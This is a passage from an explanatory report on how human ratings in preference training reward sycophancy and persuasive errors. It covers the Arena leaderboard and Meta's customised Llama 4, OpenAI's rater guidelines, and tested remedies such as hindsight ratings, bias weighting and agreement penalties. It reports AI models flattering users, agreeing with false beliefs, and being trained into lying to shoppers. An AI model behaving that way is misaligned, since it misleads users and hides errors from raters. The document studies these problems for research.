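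These estimates have the same weakness as the regression on Anthropic's preference data. If longer answers win because they are more complete, correcting for length takes away credit that a model deserves. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone, for example, may go along with better answers.

Style control also corrects only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length. It can't adjust for features that nobody has listed, and the features above don't include agreement with the voter's opinion, which is the most relevant to sycophancy.

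### A Llama 4 made for voters

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one the public could use.

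In a response quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site, and changed their rules.

To correct its ranking for tone and emoji, LMArena had a Gemini model label each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive, and added these labels and emoji use to the ranking formula. The customised Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Some of Maverick's success was therefore associated with its cheerfulness and emoji, though the correction can't prove that voters were wrong to like them.

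Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, gives a more extreme example, in which the customised Maverick was asked the time and replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Leaving ties aside, coin flips would produce about 50% disagreement, so on this evidence the votes would be worthless as a guide to quality. Such a strong claim needs independent confirmation, especially when it comes from a company selling an alternative to free votes.

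### Choosing the best of many models

The customised Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. They argue that a company can test many versions privately, release whichever scores best and not disclose the rest. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that enters its own models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

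Picking the best of N models works like picking the best of N answers. A company can gain from it by luck or by suiting voters' taste. Luck raises the winning score because every score contains random error. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above their true level on average. If the models also differ in length or cheerfulness, picking the top scorer also favors the one that voters find most pleasing.

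Singh and colleagues estimated the gain in a simulation, but their paper reports inconsistent results: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to under 52%.

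The researchers also ran a test on the site itself, entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance, as LMArena points out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

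LMArena says the advantage from selection disappears as new votes come in. New votes do remove the part of the advantage that came from luck, but if a company chose the chattiest version because voters liked it, new voters with the same taste will like it too. LMArena also says that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true only if everything voters prefer counts as an improvement.

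The two sides also disagree about whether the testing policy was fair. Singh and colleagues say it was undisclosed and favoured a few large companies. LMArena replies that the policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for. Willison thought LMArena's first reply avoided the central issue, that companies could choose the best-scoring version and hide the other scores. LMArena later planned that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for luck in the earlier ones but would still reflect voters' taste.

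Companies can also learn from the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on data mixtures that differed only in the share taken from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts, and tested general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
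|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain was large and specific to the kind of question Arena users ask. LMArena rightly objects that no people voted in this test, so it doesn't show that the model learned to exploit voters. The model may have got better at answering those questions. In a sample of the site's traffic, 7.3% of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

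### Rater guidelines and measurements in 2026

Documents seen by Cox show that by September 2026, OpenAI was paying raters on Project Lily to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as a person. User ratings had probably made its sycophancy worse. Cox also reports lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

According to Tom's Hardware, the raters look out for patronising language, too many emojis and invented personal experience, such as a reply that begins "as a chef, I like to". They also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which could help them spot flattery tailored to that person. They take extra care over medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources, according to Clubic.

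Such a guideline works best on obvious flattery, such as an answer that opens by calling the question brilliant. A rater who believes the nosebleed myth will not mark down an answer that soberly confirms it, especially as Project Lily hardly grades accuracy. Some contractors have lost their jobs for secretly letting an AI do their work. This practice could weaken the guideline further, because AI judges chose flattering answers more often than people did in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

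The new guideline's effect on the model also depends on how much weight raters' judgements receive, because enough user feedback can outweigh even better ratings. In the example with two signals, suppose the guideline doubles the primary signal's margin in favour of the plain answer, from 0.5 to 1.0. The flattering answer then scores higher once user feedback makes up more than 56% of the reward, instead of 38%.

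Instructions to raters don't show whether the model became less sycophantic. Anthropic measured sycophancy in a 2026 study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, and Willison quotes the result. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

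The 9% figure depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of sound conversations, false alarms would make up about half of that 9%. The same error rate couldn't explain the much higher figures for spirituality and relationships. On these subjects there is often no fact to check, and the user may be hoping for support. The measurement covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether Claude had improved.

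Sycophancy hadn't disappeared from OpenAI's models either, as the default GPT-5.4-mini still usually agreed with users' stated views in Naveed and Fain's experiments. That result alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's models had become more or less sycophantic since the April 2025 update. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with major models, can help when they compare an old and a new model on the same test. Even then, a lower score could come from changes to the raters' guideline, the weight of user feedback or the system prompt, or from some other change in training.

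### Raters' errors, users' wishes or the company's priorities

A model can flatter users too much because paid raters reward flattery against their instructions, because users want to be flattered, or because the company gives too much weight to momentary approval or time spent in the product. The trained model may behave the same way in each case.

OpenAI could test how much user ratings contributed to the flattery by repeating the April training without the thumbs signal and with everything else unchanged. If the flattery disappeared, the cause would be the users' ratings and the weight OpenAI gave them. If it remained, the likely causes would be the other changes and the primary signal. Controlled pairs that differ only in flattery, like those in the audits, could then show whether the error came from the raters or the reward model. OpenAI's statement that the primary signal had been restraining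 sycophancy is evidence against rater error in this case, but outsiders have no independent confirmation of it.

A thumbs-up on a flattering reply doesn't show whether the user would still want the flattery on reflection. Fortune reports that many users posted examples of the updated model's overeager tone on social media and complained about it, although users in OpenAI's trial had seemed to like the model. The people who complained may not be the ones who pressed thumbs-up, or the same person may enjoy praise in one reply and tire of it after a week. Asking users to rate the same advice again a month later, once they know how it turned out, would help separate lasting preferences from passing reactions. OpenAI's plan to offer several default personalities would also help if the company published which ones people chose and which they kept.

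Evidence about OpenAI's priorities has to come from its decisions. Thumbs ratings measure approval, not engagement, and neither of the company's accounts says that it trained GPT-4o to keep people in the product longer. But before launches it did consider usage patterns, among other results from user trials. The most informative case would be a less flattering version that users rate higher after a month but use less. If OpenAI rejected it because of the lower usage, engagement would be the better explanation.

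## Tests of remedies

If raters' errors turn out to cause a fault, a developer can change the conditions under which raters work, give them help, correct the reward learned from their labels, or stop relying on them. Better labels matter only if they lead to a better policy. A remedy can work on a fixed collection of answers and still fail in training, because training reinforces whatever faulty answers the remedy fails to catch.

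### Changing how people rate

More time helps raters who would check the facts if they had the time. In the earlier example of a tight deadline, raters prefer the right answer in most comparisons only if more than 40% of them check. Raising that share from 10% to 30% cuts the wrong answer's lead in reward from 0.97 to 0.30, but the wrong answer still gets the higher reward. Extra time also does little for raters who see no need to check, such as the one who relies on what they learned about nosebleeds as a child.

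Experts can catch that kind of mistake. If 60% of ordinary raters prefer the wrong answer and 90% of experts prefer the right one, most labels favour the right answer once experts supply more than 20% of them. Sending experts only the questions that ordinary raters can't judge would cost less, but someone has to identify those questions. Experts may also like confident prose as much as ordinary raters do.

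Separate scores for accuracy and style let the developer decide how much each should count, if raters can judge the two separately. Hosking and colleagues found that raters whose only task was to mark errors still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, so a separate accuracy score can still be biased toward assertive answers. Raters also need to agree on what each score means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

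Repeating an item exposes unstable ratings, but it doesn't catch a rater who consistently misreads "helpful" as "supportive". Detecting that misreading requires interviewing raters or comparing how different groups use the same scale. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that don't reflect an actual opinion or giving them less weight. They also note that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know", which a forced choice between two answers doesn't allow.

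These two studies measured ratings, and neither trained a policy on the improved labels. They give reason to expect a better reward but don't show how much a model trained with it would improve.

### Giving raters an AI helper

Early work on AI help for human raters used written critiques and debates. Saunders and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) had a model list the flaws in summaries, and people who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) did the same for code. Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

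In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

AI assistance can stop helping raters as they get better at the task, as happened in one set of experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). A trial on newcomers can therefore overstate how much an assistant would help people who have rated answers for months. The researchers suggest that skilled raters may need a different kind of help, and that an assistant could be built to teach raters instead.

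A helper can also mislead raters. Suppose raters working alone accept 40% of wrong answers. With a helper that flags four out of five wrong answers, they accept only 10% of the flagged ones. But they take the absence of a flag as a good sign and accept 90% of the wrong answers the helper misses. Their overall acceptance rate for wrong answers falls to 26%, which looks like a clear success despite the 90% rate on those the helper misses.

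Training against these raters would reward the mistakes that the helper misses. If such mistakes grew from 20% to 80% of the policy's errors, raters would accept 74% of its wrong answers, far more than they accepted without the helper. The danger is greatest when the helper and the policy come from the same model, since they are likely to have the same blind spots.

Debate offers some protection, because a debater can win by exposing the other side's mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging evidence that optimising debaters for persuasiveness need not mislead judges. The result doesn't show whether a general assistant would become more truthful if it were rewarded by people who had watched a debate.

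### Rating after the outcome is known

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In the shopping experiments, this led raters to reward false claims.

Liang and colleagues tried to remove that incentive by delaying the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required screen, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing that outcome.

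The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Its prediction of what a purchase will be like doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't raise its reward by making the product sound better. It could still raise its reward by steering customers towards any products the simulator consistently overrates.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one on immediate judgements and one on judgements made after the simulated outcome. They recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

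| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A company that compared the assistants by ratings collected at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Immediate ratings of the honest assistant rose with the value of the customer's decision, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between ratings and decision value for the other assistant.

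Few other remedies have been tested on trained policies with human judges. But the shoppers could choose only from a few prepared questions, and the training ratings came from simulated customers. In separate tests, the version trained on delayed ratings invented facts less often than the original model, but its sycophancy score improved only from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

The method suits advice with a clear and quick result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture a long chain of consequences. A simulator can also make the same mistake as the rater. If it predicts that tilting the head back will stop a nosebleed, the delayed rating will support the wrong answer and seem more reliable than an immediate one.

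### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Other remedies leave the raters alone and change what the reward model learns from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ( b · (r(B) − r(A)) )

The factor stands for the rater's rationality, meaning how reliably the rater picks the better answer. Developers normally use one value for all labels. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias explains a particular choice, and convert it into a factor for that label:

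b = σ( k(θ − D) )

θ is the level of suspicion, D, at which a label loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that level. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a factor of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a trap keeps nearly full weight even on a question that misleads most people.

Suppose a bias misleads three raters for every one it doesn't. The reward model then favours the correct answer only if the factor for the unbiased label is more than three times the factor for each biased label. Using the same factor for all labels can widen or narrow the gap between the scores, but it can't change which answer scores higher.

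For the main test, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 textbook biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with the answer the bias suggests, and generated labels that favoured the biased answer to varying degrees. They then trained a reward model and a policy, both based on Mistral-7B. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

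| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with equal weights | Correct answers with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle column, training amplified the errors in the labels. Labels that were wrong three quarters of the time produced a policy that was wrong 98% of the time. Adjusting the weights reversed this and hardly changed the policy's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

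The gains depended on how accurately the language model that estimated bias identified the biased answer. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the model was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

When most labels are wrong, the correction has to come from the language model that judges them. The experiment is therefore close to a test of AI feedback, and a useful comparison would be a policy trained directly on that model's choices. Horter and colleagues also needed some known answers to set θ and k, and to reverse the estimates for biases that the judge consistently got backwards. Because they generated the biased labels themselves, the result doesn't show how well the method would find bias in the choices of working raters.

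The paper also acknowledges a risk of paternalism, because the method lets a language model overrule what people said they preferred. The risk is small for the gambler's fallacy, where there is a correct answer, but larger for a preference between a gentle reply and a blunt one.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for one known fault. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees:

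corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

A(x, y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is:

λ(x) = max{ 0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) }

As in the theory section, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. In the worked example, where agreeing answers received ln 1.5 more reward than correcting ones, the penalty is 0.41. With this penalty, training at β = 5 leaves agreement at 30% instead of raising it to 76%. If training would reduce agreement without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

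Shapira and colleagues prove that a policy trained to the exact optimum of the corrected reward agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy. They also prove that, of all policies with this property, it has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, so the penalty preserves as much of the rest of the training as possible. The penalty doesn't remove the base policy's sycophancy, so in the example the trained policy still endorses the false belief in 30% of its answers.

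Calculating a penalty for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This version keeps only the average rate of agreement steady. Suppose the reward for agreement is higher than the reward for correction by 0.6 on half of the prompts and by 0.2 on the others, and the base rate of agreement is 30% on both. At β = 5, a single penalty of about 0.44 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

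Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement and someone who knows that the user's belief is false. A policy can agree without saying so, such as by mentioning only the facts that support the user. If the detector in the first example misses one in ten agreeing answers, those answers escape the penalty and training makes them more common. Agreement then ends up at 42% instead of 30%, and the detector misses nearly half of it.

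Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a policy with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that the smallest penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

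The undetected agreement in that example shows how a correction can move a problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a training experiment in which correcting for length seems to have had the same effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every hundred tokens in an answer, and trained four copies of the policy at each setting of λ.

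| Measure after training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but on open questions the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty caused none of them, so the reward model alone doesn't explain them.

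The researchers conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Their figures are stronger evidence of overconfidence than of this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the additional 19 points came from lower accuracy rather than higher stated confidence. They didn't test whether the change came from the reward model favouring confident answers, or whether the penalised policy declined to answer more often.

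The size of the effect is uncertain too. With four copies per setting, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

There is nevertheless a good reason to expect such shifts. Under weak optimisation, the theory section's formula gives the change in confidence as β times its covariance with the reward. Subtracting λ times the length from the reward turns this into:

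change in confidence ≈ β · [ Cov(confidence, r) − λ · Cov(confidence, length) ]

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the second covariance is negative, and the length penalty itself rewards confidence. Suppose half of the base policy's answers contain a 30-token caveat, and the reward model gives the same score with or without it. A penalty of one point per hundred tokens then gives answers without the caveat a 0.3-point advantage. At β = 5, their share rises from 50% to 82%. Real reward models often give answers with caveats lower scores, which adds to the effect.

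A shift can also happen without any such correlation if the developer trains until the policy has moved a set distance from the base policy. When two equally strong, normally distributed features contribute to the reward independently, removing one makes the other grow 41% more, because all of the permitted movement then goes in its direction. If the developer keeps β the same instead, removing one of two independent features leaves the other's growth unchanged.

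Answer length may be linked to agreement with the user as well as to confidence. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour taking the user's side. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

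### A length correction that measured the wrong thing

Some corrections fail even on the bias they target. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length across many answers, then subtracts the curve from the reward. On everyday requests, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04.

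That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a request for an essay gets answers of 400 and 500 tokens that both score 5, and a request for a date gets answers of 50 and 150 tokens that both score 1. Length has no effect within either pair, but the reward rises by about one point per hundred tokens across all four answers. Subtracting this trend makes the reward model favour the shorter answer to each prompt.

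The method often failed to remove the length bias. In best-of-64 selection on everyday requests, it strengthened the link between reward and length within each prompt on three of the four newer reward models, and in all three cases the link now favoured short answers. The selected answers got slightly worse with two of the five reward models, slightly better with two, and stayed about the same with one. On school mathematics, the method strengthened the link on all four newer models in favour of long answers, and accuracy with one of them fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

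Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction from inside the reward model, did better on everyday requests. It weakened the link between length and reward within prompts on all five reward models and improved the selected answers on four. The method estimates the length direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, and answers to the same prompt are also what is compared during selection. Fein helped write both papers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

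*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction will succeed. The proof constructs four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test answers. Every test score is identical across the four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training, one policy improves cleanly and another improves while a second bias grows. The other two get worse, one because of a new bias and one because the correction removed something useful.

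A survey of 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. The survey recommends testing a correction on at least two different starting policies, with best-of-N selection or a short training run. Besides correctness, the tests should track length, confidence and sycophancy in the new policy's answers.

### Replacing raters with AI judges or automatic checks

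A developer could avoid raters' weaknesses by using something other than raters. AI judges and automatic checks remove different errors.

| Source of error | AI judge | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, deadlines and fear of a reviewer | Removed | Removed |
| Liking for flattery or a confident tone | Often inherited, sometimes stronger | Removed |
| False beliefs that many raters share | Reduced if the judge knows better | Removed if the reference answer is right |
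| Facts missing from what the rater sees | Remains unless the judge sees more | Removed only where the check looks |

Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, because the bias they describe comes from raters' preferences. That argument is stronger for rules that don't depend on anyone's taste than for AI judges, which learned from human text and often from human preferences. In audits by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose flattering answers more often than people did.

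The AI judge in the shopping experiments, a simulated customer, had no deadline and no wage to lose. But it couldn't see the product any better than a person could, so training on its immediate judgements still taught the assistant to lie.

Rubrics can introduce their own bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, so a policy trained on the rubric wrote longer answers even though no human preference for length was involved.

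An automatic check removes the human rater whose tastes a model could exploit, and Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in its reward as a specification mistake. The programs that passed two easy tests and failed the rest show that such mistakes matter a great deal. Good checks exist for formal proofs, many programs, and questions with a short known answer. In a medical or legal answer, they can verify details such as a dose or a citation, but not whether the advice suits the person who asked.

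Nobody has an answer key for whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, whether a reply to a quarrel is fair, or how bluntly to criticise a first novel. These are also the tasks on which people most want to be agreed with. As developers switch to automatic rewards for checkable tasks, human judgement will mainly influence tasks where its errors are hardest to detect.

### A worked audit

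A developer can test any of these remedies by measuring how often raters accept wrong answers before and after training. Planting the same wrong answers both times isn't enough, because a change would then show that the raters had changed, not the policy. The audit has to use the policy's own mistakes and keep the planted answers as a control:

1. Collect questions with settled answers that raters aren't likely to know, and have experts confirm the answers without a time limit.
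2. Have the policy answer them before and after training, and keep the questions that it gets wrong both times. If that is a fifth of the questions, 353 usable ones require about 1,765 at the start.
3. Mix both sets of wrong answers into raters' ordinary work, under the usual guideline and deadline, and ask whether each answer is correct. Add correct answers from both versions and a fixed set of planted wrong ones.
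4. Hide which version wrote each answer, show no rater the same question twice, and keep these ratings out of the training data.
5. Compare the false positive rates, meaning the share of wrong answers that raters accept from each version.

The number of wrong answers needed depends on the size of the rise the developer wants to detect. If p₁ is the false positive rate before training and p₂ the rate after it, a standard approximation for the number of independent judgements per version is:

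n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 wrong answers from each version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,372 from each.

With 100 wrong answers per version, the audit would miss a rise from 30% to 40% about two times in three, and would reliably detect only rises of about 19 points or more. Wen and colleagues used samples of roughly that size, which were adequate because the rates in their experiments rose by 18 to 24 points.

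These figures assume independent judgements. If each rater judges 20 of the wrong answers from a version, and one rater's judgements have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the earlier formula for correlated ratings multiplies the required number by 1.95. The audit then needs about 689 judgements per version, from about 35 raters. Using more raters with fewer answers each would reduce the total number of judgements.

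To test a remedy, the developer trains another policy with the remedy in place and compares its mistakes with the ordinary trained policy's on questions that both get wrong. Changes in the length, stated confidence or agreement with the user of these answers would reveal some cases of bias substitution. The audit can't cover tasks without settled answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* adds that once AI ratings become as good as experts', researchers may need new ways to collect the reference labels that such tests rely on.

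The controls help separate the possible causes of a higher false positive rate. If raters also accept more of the fixed planted answers, they have become more lenient or more hurried. If they accept more of the policy's correct answers too, its writing may have become more convincing overall. If acceptance rises only for the policy's wrong answers, training has made its mistakes harder to spot, and the remedy has failed even if the learned reward and average approval have risen.
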